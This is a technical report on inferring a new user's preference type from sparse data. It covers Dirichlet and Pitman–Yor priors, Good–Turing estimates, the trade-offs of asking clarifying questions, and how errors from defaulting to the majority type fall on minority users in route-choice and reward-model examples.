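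*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* extends the analysis to choices between two answers. Its error bound depends on how much evidence the pooled data contain about the least-tested part of a person's preferences, which may be little even when there are many comparisons. For example, a thousand comparisons between answers that differ in length but not formality hardly help a system learn whether someone likes formal answers. When the data are this uneven, one well-chosen comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones.

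### Situations in which all types act alike

More trips of the same kind can make up for having too few, but only if some types would act differently on them. Suppose drivers of both types always take the fast route at night. A night trip then has the same likelihood under either type, so even a thousand night trips provide zero nats of information about the driver's type.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning in a single fixed environment with learning in environments that the system can choose. Behaviour in a single fixed environment cannot identify the true reward function. If the system can freely change what each action leads to, it can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically.

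A decade later, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to choose from a limited set of environments. For each environment, they calculate how much a demonstrator's behaviour would change if one component of the reward function changed. If the behaviour would not change at all, nobody can estimate that component from that environment, however many demonstrations they collect there. This happens with rewards for unreachable states, and when a bonus for entering a place always comes with an equal penalty for leaving it.

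Their system first tries every environment in turn to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most information about what the earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In the experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods to learn an equally transferable reward function. This approach suits a robotics laboratory, which can easily change the weight or friction of an object. A car manufacturer cannot arrange roadworks for a new owner, so it may have to wait until she meets some. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from a person's first demonstrations, identifies the reward features they barely tested, and requests new demonstrations that test those features.

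Economists have studied the same problem in surveys that follow many people over time. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) proves that three observations per person can be enough to identify the types in a population and their shares. In the paper's simple case, the observed circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. The result concerns what a researcher can learn from a large population, so it does not mean that three observations are enough to classify one newcomer.

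The number of types is also hard to establish. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) notes that the data generally identify only a lower limit, since types that act alike in every observed situation look like one type. A newcomer can therefore seem to have a new type when earlier users already share it. For example, drivers who like the motorway for its speed might be grouped with drivers who like it for its lack of junctions. If a newcomer's first trips take place during roadworks, she may fit no type on the list, although many of the earlier drivers share her tastes.

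### Mistakes that look like preferences

The system can also assign a newcomer to the wrong type if its model of how people make mistakes is wrong. Suppose a new driver likes the fast route as much as any member of type A, but she doesn't know the area, so she misses the turning and ends up on the scenic route three times in ten. If the log contains a type that takes the fast route 70% of the time, each of her trips favours that type over type A by 0.15 nats on average. Ten trips multiply the odds of the wrong type by more than four, and more trips like these increase the odds further.

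If she learns the way and starts to drive like the rest of type A, her later trips become evidence for type A, but it takes about 13 of them to cancel out ten early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning, and notes that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators assumed their behaviour was fixed. That assumption is least plausible for new owners and new users.

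*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theoretical basis for this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone generally cannot reveal both a person's reward function and how the person turns it into actions. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The Boltzmann model is safe only for people who choose the best action more often than any other. Hong and colleagues found in 2023 that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward.

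Villin and colleagues assume that the system knows how noisy the demonstrator is. If this assumption is wrong, it does less damage than some other errors, because their guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour.

Repeated answers from the same person can separate random slips from lasting preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous raters who split evenly when forced to choose between two answers. The raters might all be choosing at random, they might form two camps with fixed and opposite preferences, or they might have no preference and pick one only because they must. All three populations produce the same data, however many raters take part.

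If raters answer the same question twice, members of the two camps give the same answer both times, whereas the others contradict themselves half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the lasting part of the disagreement equals twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Repeating questions cannot distinguish random choice from indifference, but offering an option to abstain can. Repeating questions also does not expose a mistake that someone makes every time, such as always misreading the same road sign.

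Repeated comparisons are scarce in practice. An earlier proof showed that if each user makes only one comparison, it can be impossible to correctly rank AI models by their average value to users, even with unlimited users. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on this proof and shows that the number of repeats needed per user and task is modest, growing only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two models. But in the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Those votes were not necessarily repeats of the same comparison.

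Schwarzer and colleagues do not need a model of mistakes because they train on behaviour for which the true reward is already known. A neural network learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, including clumsy attempts and gestures that only signal what the person wants. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of imperfect demonstrators. A carmaker could collect training data by giving test drivers a stated goal and recording how they pursue it, errors included. But the method assumes that later users behave like the people in the training data, so it would need examples of lost drivers before it could interpret the trips of someone new to the area.

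## Is a type's past frequency good evidence about the next person?

When a new driver has made too few trips to reveal her type, the prior largely determines how the system treats her. In the route example, the Chinese restaurant process gives her an 80% prior probability of belonging to type A, because 80 of the 99 earlier drivers did. This estimate is sound only if she comes from the same population as they did.

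### Exchangeability

This counting assumes what statisticians call *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the same drivers is equally probable, so a driver's place in the order is not evidence about her type. Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, credit the definition to Bruno de Finetti, who also proved that an unlimited sequence is exchangeable exactly when it behaves like independent random draws from one population whose shares of each type we do not know. Each earlier driver therefore improves our estimate of those shares. If we already knew the shares, we could learn nothing more about the next driver's type from the log.

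The assumption is reasonable if buyers arrive at random. It fails if the first buyers were enthusiasts who wanted a fast car and ordinary commuters came later. It also fails if the manufacturer enters a country with different tastes, or changes the product in a way that attracts different drivers, for instance by making the cabin quieter. In all three cases, the counts are correct for earlier buyers but are poor evidence about the next one.

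A wrong prior lasts longest when the types are similar, which is also when the system depends on it most. Suppose that type B outnumbers type A by 80 to 19 in the new country, the reverse of their ratio in the log. The old counts then make the log-odds wrong by 2.9 nats. About two trips by a type B driver would correct this error. If type B were more like type A, taking the fast route 70% of the time instead of 20%, the correction would take about 19 trips.

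A designer can check the exchangeability assumption against the log. Suppose ten of the latest 20 drivers belonged to type B, when we would expect about four. If the assumption held, the chance of seeing so many would be about 1 in 2,500. The rule itself would not adjust for such a trend.

One remedy is to assume exchangeability only among people from the same country or period, but this leaves fewer people in each group. A manufacturer with five customers in a new country can hardly estimate how common each type is there, so it has to use the old log as well or give the prior little weight. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues, 2015) also discusses priors that change over time.

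### The chance of a type that nobody has shown before

Even when exchangeability holds, the rule estimates the probability of a new type from only α and M, the number of earlier people in the log. The estimate is the same whether those people fall into two large types or many of them are the only member of their type.

Under a Dirichlet process, the chance that the next person is a new type doesn't depend on how many types have been found so far. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) credits Regazzini with the first proof, in 1978, that no other prior in a broad family has this property. De Blasi and colleagues call it "too restrictive", because the number of types found so far indicates how varied the population is.

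The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, sets the probability of a new type to the number of people who are the only one of their type, divided by the number of people in the log. If we remove each of 100 drivers from the log in turn and treat that driver as the newcomer, every driver who is the only one of their type counts as a new type. If there are ten such drivers, ten of the 100 trials produce a new type, so the estimate is 10%. The Chinese restaurant process rule with α = 1 gives about 1%. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes that the Good–Turing estimate makes no assumption about how the population divides into types.

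A defender of the rule can reply that the system can infer α from the number of types in the log instead of fixing it at 1. The table compares the three estimates for two logs, each with 100 people and 12 types.

| Log | Rule with α = 1 | Rule with α fitted to the log | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large types and ten people who are each the only one of their kind | 1.0% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Twelve types with eight or nine members each | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0% |

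Fitting α gives 3.35 for both logs, because both contain 12 types. The resulting probability of a new type is about 3%, which is an improvement for the first log but still only a third of the Good–Turing estimate. Setting α to 11 would raise the probability to 10%, but we would then expect about 26 types among 100 people instead of the 12 observed.

The Pitman–Yor process closes most of this gap with a second parameter, the discount s, which lies between 0 and 1 in the version relevant here. If the log contains K types, then:

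P(known type k) = (nₖ − s) / (α + M)

P(new type) = (α + s · K) / (α + M)

This prior subtracts a fraction s of one member from each known type's count and gives the total to new types. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, use the fact that the share of types with a single member then approaches s as the log grows. In the first log this share is 10/12, so setting s = 0.83 and α = 1 gives a 10.9% probability of a new type, close to the Good–Turing estimate. Favaro and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree in large samples if the Good–Turing counts are suitably smoothed. Subtracting s hardly affects the majority, since a type with 80 members still counts as about 79.

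The difference between 1% and 10% matters for a newcomer with few trips, because a similar increase in the route example halved the number of trips she needed to be recognised as a new type.

But in the original route example, nobody is the only one of their type, so the Good–Turing estimate gives a new type a probability of zero, just as a closed list does. If ten people in 100 were each the only one of their type, the estimate's standard error would be at least about three percentage points. It also assumes that we can tell what type each person is. An ecologist can usually identify a beetle's species, but we have to infer a reward type from noisy behaviour. An erratic drive can end up alone in a type, as one did in Rajasekaran and colleagues' simulation, and such errors would inflate the estimate. A clustering method that forces unusual people into large types would lower the estimate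 by hiding people who are the only one of their type.

### How one misplaced newcomer affects the next

The system's earlier decisions can also make past counts wrong. With hard assignment, placing a newcomer in type A adds one to that type's count. If the system then refits the type's reward function to all its members, her trips pull the function towards her habits. Both changes make the system more likely to place the next similar person in type A.

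Suppose new drivers who use each route half the time keep arriving. The system assigns each driver after four trips, with α = 1, and gives every member equal weight when it refits type A. The table below gives the assignment probabilities for the next such driver.

| Similar drivers already placed in type A | Type A's fitted rate for the fast route | Type A | Type B | New type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
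| 0 | 0.90 | 55.5% | 41.7% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 25.7% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 80.7% | 18.0% | 1.2% |

The log now contains 20 people with the same new habit, yet the system is less likely to recognise the next person who has it. She would need 26 evenly split trips before the probability of a new type passed 50%, compared with 20 for the first such driver. The system also predicts the original members of type A less accurately, because they still take the fast route 90% of the time. FLAIR has a related weakness, since its later strategies depend on its early demonstrations.

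Keeping the old trips and revisiting the assignments solves this problem. Suppose each of the 20 drivers has now made eight trips, four on each route. With the original rates for types A and B, each driver considered alone has only an 8% probability of belonging to a new type. But when all 20 are considered together, it is about 470 times as probable that they share one new type as that they all belong to type B, the better of the two known types.

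Correction is slow if the system revisits these drivers one at a time. When it removes one driver and leaves the other 19 in type A, the distorted rate still fits her fairly well, and a new type gets a probability of only 2.7%. The system would have to repeat this many times before a new type formed and survived. It can speed up the correction by testing whether to move a whole set of similar people at once, or by sorting everyone again from scratch. Soft assignment reduces the problem at the start, because it treats the first such driver as only about half a member of type A, but it still distorts the counts.

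### How people group strangers

Psychologists have used the Chinese restaurant process to model how people solve the same problem when they meet someone new. *Social Structure Learning*, a 2020 review by Gershman and Cikara, describes the basic model, in which an observer uses the process as a prior to sort strangers into hidden groups by their choices. The review also uses the model to explain how infants learn about other people's tastes. At 14 months, infants offer an adult the food they like themselves, even after watching the adult choose something else. Showing them several adults with different tastes helps them tell preferences apart, which the model explains as an increase in the infant's estimate of α.

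Lau, Gershman and Cikara (2020), in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, tested whether adults group strangers or only compare each one with themselves. In each of six rounds, 42 participants learned the positions of three strangers, A, B and C, on eight political issues. They then chose whether to side with A or B on an unknown issue. A always took the opposite position to B. Participants were more likely to choose B when C agreed with them more often, even after the researchers controlled for how often B agreed with them. Grouping would produce this effect because C can link the participant and B, but comparing each stranger only with oneself would not.

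*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) comes closest to the newcomer problem. It uses a Dirichlet process model in which each person belongs to a hidden group. The group influences the person's utility function (a reward function in this report's terms) and a visible cue such as colour. An observer who has learned how cues relate to tastes can predict what a stranger wants before watching her choose.

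The first of the three experiments had no groups. In a simple computer game, 150 participants earned more points for one colour of gem than for another. They watched two simulated characters, one of whom always chose yellow gems and the other purple. The game then hid the gems, and participants could follow either character to a gem. They followed the character who shared their preference on 126 of 144 paths, or 87.5%.

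The second experiment, with 150 new participants, introduced the groups. Items differed in colour and shape, and each participant cared about only one of these. Simulated characters came from two groups, one reddish and one bluish, but participants were not told that the groups existed. Participants watched two members of each group make choices, then decided which of two strangers to follow, one from each group. When the groups differed on the quality that the participant cared about, participants followed the stranger from the better-matched group on 79% of paths if they had no colour of their own, 78% if their own colour matched that group, and 69% if it matched the other group. When the groups differed only on the other quality, participants' choices were no different from chance.

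In the third experiment, 60 participants agreed with one group about colour and with the other about shape. Before each choice, they learned whether the hidden items differed in colour or shape. When the items differed in colour, participants followed the group that shared their colour preference on 72% of paths if they had no colour of their own, and on 61% if they did. When the items differed in shape, they followed the other group on 69% and 76% of paths, respectively. Participants who always copied their own group, or the group they had agreed with most often, would not switch in this way.

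These experiments show that people can learn what a cue predicts and ignore it when it predicts nothing useful. They are weaker evidence that people track how often each type has appeared and use that to judge the next person. In the second experiment, participants watched equal numbers from each group, so group size gave them no reason to favour either. Both strangers came from groups that the participants had already observed, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise a new type.

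*Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, 2025) examined how people sort others into groups of unequal size. In the first of its seven experiments, 284 participants learned the political positions of eight invented people. Seven of the eight nearly always agreed with each other, while the eighth disagreed with them on anywhere from none to all of the issues, depending on the condition. The researchers used participants' similarity ratings to estimate how many groups they perceived. The average was 1.7 when the eighth person disagreed on a quarter of the issues, 1.9 at half and 2.4 at all of them. Participants tended to keep the eighth person in the group when the disagreement was mild, and began to separate that person at about 50% disagreement.

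Martinez and colleagues also simulated how an unusual person affects a group's profile. Someone who differs a little shifts it slightly, someone who differs moderately shifts it more, and someone who differs greatly is put in a separate group and leaves it unchanged. The drivers who split their trips evenly are in the middle range, where they can distort type A without differing enough to be separated from it. The evidence from people is mixed. The researchers expected participants to become less confident about a new group member as the unusual person deviated more, then more confident again once they had separated that person from the group. Only two of the experiments showed this pattern on the planned measure.

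None of these studies measures how often the rule would be right about a carmaker's customers. Agreement between the model and human judgements shows that people reason in a similar way, but both could make the same errors. Davis, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2026), in *Inferring the internal structure of groups through the integration of statistical learning*, explicitly separate matching human judgements from being correct. They also use a Chinese restaurant process, and they deliberately showed people too little evidence to settle how a group was organised. They wanted to compare people's uncertainty with the model's, not to test whether people found the true structure. The experimenters in all these studies also controlled who appeared and what each cue meant, whereas a deployed system would face new countries and changed products.

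### Using visible cues as priors

Taylor-Davies and colleagues' model suggests an alternative to raw frequency. Instead of counting everyone, the system can count earlier people who share a visible cue with the newcomer:

P(type k | cue) ∝ nₖ · P(cue | type k)

Suppose that 25 of the 99 earlier drivers bought a touring package with their car, ten from type A and 15 from type B. If we ignore the small chance of a new type, a newcomer with the package has a 60% probability of belonging to type B, instead of 19%. For a newcomer without the package, the probability is 5%. Buying the package is 1.8 nats of evidence for type B, more than an average trip by a type B driver provides. This evidence is also available before the first trip.

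Using the cue also weakens the exchangeability assumption, because the newcomer only has to resemble a random earlier driver with the same cue. If touring packages become more popular, the system's prior adjusts automatically, as long as the mix of reward types among people who buy the package stays the same.

Using the cue reduces the number of errors but also changes who is misclassified. If the system classified the 99 earlier drivers by raw frequency before their first trips, it would put everyone in type A and be wrong about all 19 members of type B. With the cue, it would be wrong about 14 people: four type B drivers without the package and ten type A drivers with it. These ten would get the wrong routes because of what other buyers of the package prefer.

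If the cue were nationality or age instead of a touring package, we would call this stereotyping. *Structure learning principles of stereotype change* (Gershman and Cikara, 2022) defines a stereotype in the same mathematical terms, as a belief about the distribution of traits given membership of a group. The paper stresses that such a belief can be rational given the evidence and still be false. In its model, the estimate for a small group stays closer to the observer's prior because the observer has met few of its members. Suppose that half of the drivers with each of two cues belong to type B. The log contains 200 drivers with one cue and four with the other, and the system starts each estimate at 19%, weighted as if it had already seen ten drivers. It then estimates a 49% share of type B for the common cue but only 28% for the rare one. The system therefore treats drivers with the rare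 cue more like the majority, although the two groups have the same mix of tastes.

Frequent categories create the opposite risk. Gershman and Cikara explain in their review that groups such as race and gender have a high prior in the model because people encounter them so often. People may therefore keep using them when a finer grouping would fit the evidence better. But they also cite a 2018 study by Lau and others in which people first grouped strangers by visual cues, then quickly regrouped them after learning how they behaved.

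A system can do the same if it uses the cue only to set the prior and then keeps updating. For a driver with the touring package, one trip on the fast route lowers the probability of type B from 60% to 25%. If type B drivers took the fast route 70% of the time, the same trip would lower it only to 54%, so the cue would influence her routes for longer.

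## Who bears the errors of the majority default, and when asking helps

When a newcomer has supplied no data, assigning her to the most common type gives the system its best chance of being right, if the prior is correct. In the route example, putting everyone in type A produces 20 errors per 100 newcomers. Assigning them at random in proportion to the types would produce about 32, because it would also misassign 16 members of type A.

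The default can also work well in practice. Bose and colleagues measured it while testing CAPE, a system that asks new users how they want a language model to answer. On their scale, a generic answer scores 0% and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100%. Answers written for the population's average preferences, without asking the user anything, scored 72% to 82%, depending on the subject.

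But the default's 20 errors all fall on people outside type A. Observing a few trips reduces the number of errors but still leaves them unevenly distributed. Suppose again that the smaller type takes the fast route 70% of the time instead of 20%. After three trips, choosing the most probable type misclassifies 78% of the smaller type and only 3% of type A. As a result, 87% of the errors fall on the smaller type, which makes up 19% of the drivers.

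Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found a similar imbalance in reward models for language models. In one of their datasets, 60% of users had one preference type, 25% had another, and three minority types had 5% each. A single reward function predicted 79% of choices by users of the two larger types but only 31% of choices by the others. The minority result was worse than chance because the function had learned to score the answers these users rejected above the ones they chose. Two methods that personalise the reward function did little or no better for the minority, at 31% and 34%, while a third reached 70%. *PAFO* attributes the imbalance to common preferences supplying more training examples, and more consistent ones, so that they dominate training even when a model can represent individual tastes.

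### A model of costly questions

A system that can talk to its users can ask what they want instead of guessing. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this choice. For example, a traveller asks a language model to plan a trip, and her request leaves n yes-or-no features open, such as whether to include a certain museum or restaurant.

In the model, each user belongs to one of two groups. The larger group's share of the population is the *majority share*. Members of this group start with "no" for every feature and members of the other group start with "yes". Each preference then flips with probability p, the noise, which is below one half. The system knows the majority share and the noise but not the user's group. It asks about k of the features, receives truthful answers and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

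U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. One question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong feature.

Suppose the majority share is 90%, with six open features and no noise. If the system asks nothing, it gives everyone the majority's plan. Majority users get a utility of 6 and minority users get 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking one question would reveal the user's group with certainty and give everyone 5. A system that maximises average utility therefore doesn't ask, because nine users in ten would each lose 1 and only one would gain 5.

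With no noise, guessing gets an average of n × (1 − majority share) open features wrong, while asking takes one question. If a question counts as much as one wrong feature, asking with a 90% majority is worthwhile only when more than ten features are open. Noise makes a question harder to justify. By Bayes' rule, a single answer can overturn the prior only if p, the chance that an answer is wrong, is below the minority's share, here 10%. Two matching answers can overturn it if p is below 25%, so a second question is sometimes worthwhile when one would not be enough.

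Park and colleagues calculated the best number of questions to ask in a range of cases. With a 90% majority and three or six features, asking nothing gave the highest average utility at every noise level. With 30 features, asking a question sometimes gave higher average utility than asking nothing. When the groups were equal in size and there were more than two features, one question was best at low noise, but asking nothing was best when p was close to one half. This is because the answer then gives little information about the user's group, and the group gives little information about her other preferences.

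### Giving more weight to people who are badly served

Maximising the average treats a point lost by a well-served user as equal to a point gained by a badly served one. Park and colleagues also consider an objective that does not:

W = E[U^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ measures aversion to inequality. When γ is 0, W is the average utility. As γ grows, gains for people with low utility count for more. As γ goes to infinity, only the worst results matter. In the six-feature example with γ = 0.5, asking nothing gives W = 4.41 and asking one question gives W = 4.47, so the system now asks.

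An inequality-averse system might hedge if it could not ask. As γ approaches 1, maximising W becomes the same as maximising the average logarithm of utility, which rules out any plan that leaves someone with zero. The best plan then sets five features to suit the majority and one to suit the minority. Majority users get 5 and minority users get 1, which lowers the average from 5.4 to 4.6. Park and colleagues show that a mixed plan can be best even after the system has asked some questions. Choosing between the two pure plans at random would not help, because W depends on the utility people end up with rather than their chances beforehand.

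As γ increases and the planner cares more about inequality, the best number of questions can rise and then fall. With two equal groups, 10% noise and ten or 25 features, it eventually returns to zero. The worst possible utility is zero, which happens when every guess is wrong. If the system guesses all ten features, at least one guess is almost certain to be right, but if it asks about nine and guesses the last, a single mistake leaves the user with zero utility, because the nine questions cancel the benefit of the nine correct features.

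Park and colleagues then tested how many questions it would be best to ask 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked, and deducted 0.3 points per question instead of one point. A decision tree chose the order of the questions.

| Inequality aversion (γ) | Best number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 |

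At γ = 0, asking one or two questions took away more utility than it added, and the benefit began with the third. Asking about all ten preferences gives everyone the same utility, 7 out of 10, but the average is lower than with four questions. The best number of questions doesn't fall again at high γ, because each question takes away little utility and so raises the minimum. If the system guesses all of a person's remaining preferences wrong after k questions, that person still has 0.7k points, whereas in the theoretical model they have zero for any k.

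The sushi test used recorded rankings, so nobody had to answer questions, and the researchers chose the penalty for asking one. They also assume that the penalty is the same for every user, but answering may be much harder for someone who struggles to put preferences into words or who is driving.

### Choosing the question

The standard way to choose a question is to estimate how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the person. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this *expected information gain*, a measure that goes back to work by Lindley in 1956. For a newcomer who belongs to one of several types, it is

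gain = H(answer) − Σₖ P(type k) · H(answer | type k)

H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of one bit, and a certain answer has zero. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the person's type.

The table compares three invented questions for a newcomer in the original route example, leaving out the small chance of a new type.

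| Question | "Yes" in type A | "Yes" in type B | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the type is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you play music while driving? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Would you take the fast route tomorrow? | 90% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Would you drive ten minutes longer for a scenic road? | 5% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The music question has the least predictable answer but gives no information about her type. The scenic road question is the best of the three. A "yes" raises the probability of type B from 19% to 82%, and a "no" lowers it to about 1%.

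A positive information gain doesn't guarantee that a question will prevent errors. If the smaller type took the fast route 70% of the time, asking about tomorrow's route would still yield 0.03 bits. But type A would remain the most probable type after either answer, so with hard assignment the question would take up the newcomer's time without changing her assignment.

The questions that best separate known types may be poor at revealing a new one. A newcomer who belongs to neither type will answer "yes" or "no" to the scenic-road question, and the system will shift probability towards B or A respectively. Suppose 99% of both known types take the motorway at night. Asking the newcomer whether she does cannot separate A from B, but if a new type is equally likely to give either answer, a "no" raises the probability that she is a new type from 1% to about 34%.

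Questions also differ in how much effort they take and how often people answer them. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing the question with the most expected bits per unit of burden, such as response time or mental effort. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for the probability that the person responds. If half of all newcomers skipped the scenic-road question, and skipping it revealed nothing, its expected gain would fall to 0.24 bits. The question about tomorrow's route would then be slightly better if everyone answered it.

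Language models don't reliably choose good questions by themselves. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out. Their method has the language model list possible answers, discards those that conflict with what the user has said, and calculates the gain from each candidate question. It raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37 percentage points compared with simply prompting a model to ask questions, and it also improved film recommendations.

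### CAPE: five questions for a new user

CAPE applies this approach to preferences about answers. It learns which preferences tend to occur together from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. When a new user states one preference, CAPE updates its estimates of all the others, including those it will never ask about. It chooses each question either by information gain or by how uncertain the answer is, depending on which worked better in validation. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

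Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on problems not used in its training, with 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE could ask about 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, but the average user cared about only two to four. The reinforcement-learned questioner in the table is an eight-billion-parameter language model that learned which questions to ask by using the scores of the final answers. The table's figures are percentages of the full-knowledge score.

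| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement-learned questioner | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

With five questions, CAPE closed 16% to 29% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge. Most of its success came from the learned links between preferences. Without them, its score stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. Choosing the questions adaptively rather than at random saved about one question.

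The reinforcement-learned questioner did worse than asking nothing in three of the four subjects. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. In one example, it began by asking two users about conversational tone. The first liked it and the second strongly disliked it, but the questioner asked both the same remaining questions. It found one of the first user's three preferences and none of the second's. CAPE responded to the second user's dislike by asking about formal definitions, and it found all three preferences of both users. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases.

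Bose and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation of frontier models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic one. A new user can therefore spend time answering questions and then get a worse result.

CAPE's users were all simulated, and real people may give inconsistent answers or change their minds. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how much of the gain went to people with rare tastes. Learned links between preferences can also create a majority default. If most people who like formal definitions dislike humour, the system will tend to write humourless answers for someone who likes both, unless it asks about humour.

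### What the remedies cost, and who pays

A system that can't ask, or has already asked as much as users will tolerate, can change how it assigns newcomers. One such change, raising α, helps only people whose type is absent from the log. It leaves the prior odds of type A over type B at 80 to 19, so it doesn't help type B drivers. It can even hurt them. After ten trips, the system would mistake about 3% of type B drivers and 1% of type A drivers for a new type with α = 10, but none with α = 1.

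To protect members of a known minority, the designer can make errors on them count for more. The system then assigns a newcomer to type B if

P(type B | X) · c_B > P(type A | X) · c_A

Here c_B is the cost of wrongly treating a type B driver as type A, and c_A is the cost of the opposite error. Setting c_B to 80/19 times c_A, or about 4.2, cancels the effect of the prior, so the choice between the two types depends only on the driver's trips.

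The next table compares this rule with waiting and asking. It covers 99 newcomers, 80 of type A and 19 of a smaller type that takes the fast route 70% of the time. We use the question about the scenic road and assume that 95% of the smaller type and 5% of type A answer "yes".

| Way of deciding | Type A drivers misassigned | Smaller type misassigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type after 3 trips | 2.2 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
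| Same, with errors on the smaller type weighted 4.2 times | 21.7 | 6.5 | 28.2 |
| Most probable type after 20 trips | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Most probable type after 3 trips and one question | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Weighting the errors cuts the number that fall on the smaller type by more than half, but it raises the total by about 11 and leaves type A with more of them. This may be worthwhile if assigning someone the wrong type does much more harm in the smaller group. For example, a wrong assignment would harm a driver who chooses quiet roads because she panics on motorways more than one who would only arrive a little later.

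Waiting until the 20th trip reduces errors in the smaller group without a large increase in type A's. But the system still has to recommend routes for the first 19 trips. If it recommends type A's routes, members of the smaller type get routes that suit them less during that time. If it recommends a compromise such as the ring road, the majority is also worse off, because its members prefer the fast route. Asking the question produces the fewest errors in the table, but all 99 newcomers have to answer it.

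Soft assignment limits the damage from a wrong guess once there is some evidence. If the newcomer's first trip is on the scenic route, type A's probability falls to about 35%. A system that averages the two original types' reward functions then recommends the ring road, which suits both types fairly well, while hard assignment switches to the scenic route. But before the first trip, neither soft assignment nor shrinkage avoids the majority default.

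### Extra weight for the minority during training

Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of protecting minority users when training a reward model. The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly on the dataset with five preference types.

| Training method | Minority users | Majority users |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 72.7% | 76.4% |
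| Further training on minority users only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Group specialists combined into one model | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Extra weight raised accuracy by three percentage points for minority users and lowered it by two for the majority. Because the majority was much larger, overall accuracy fell. But the same method improved accuracy for both groups on the paper's other dataset, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

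The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' own method. It trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the preferences of the right specialist for each user. This improved accuracy for both groups, so some of the minority's errors came from how the model learned rather than from an unavoidable conflict with the majority. The method needs group labels only during training. It also uses a vector learned for each user, which a new user doesn't have yet, so the results don't show that it would help new users.

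*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studied conversations in which people seeking emotional support regularly rated the helper's messages from one to five stars. It classed users as the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars, which put 81.4% of conversations in the majority. Both groups preferred emotional responses, such as reflecting the person's feelings, to questions and advice, but the difference was larger in the minority. Minority users gave high ratings to 44% of emotional responses and 33% of other responses, compared with 94% and 91% for majority users.

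Their method starts with two copies of a language model. It assigns each user to the copy that better predicts that user's conversations, retrains each copy on its own users, and repeats both steps. With their best version of the model, the method raised the score for predicting satisfaction from 0.37 to 0.70 for the minority and from 0.85 to 0.87 for the majority, where 1 is perfect.

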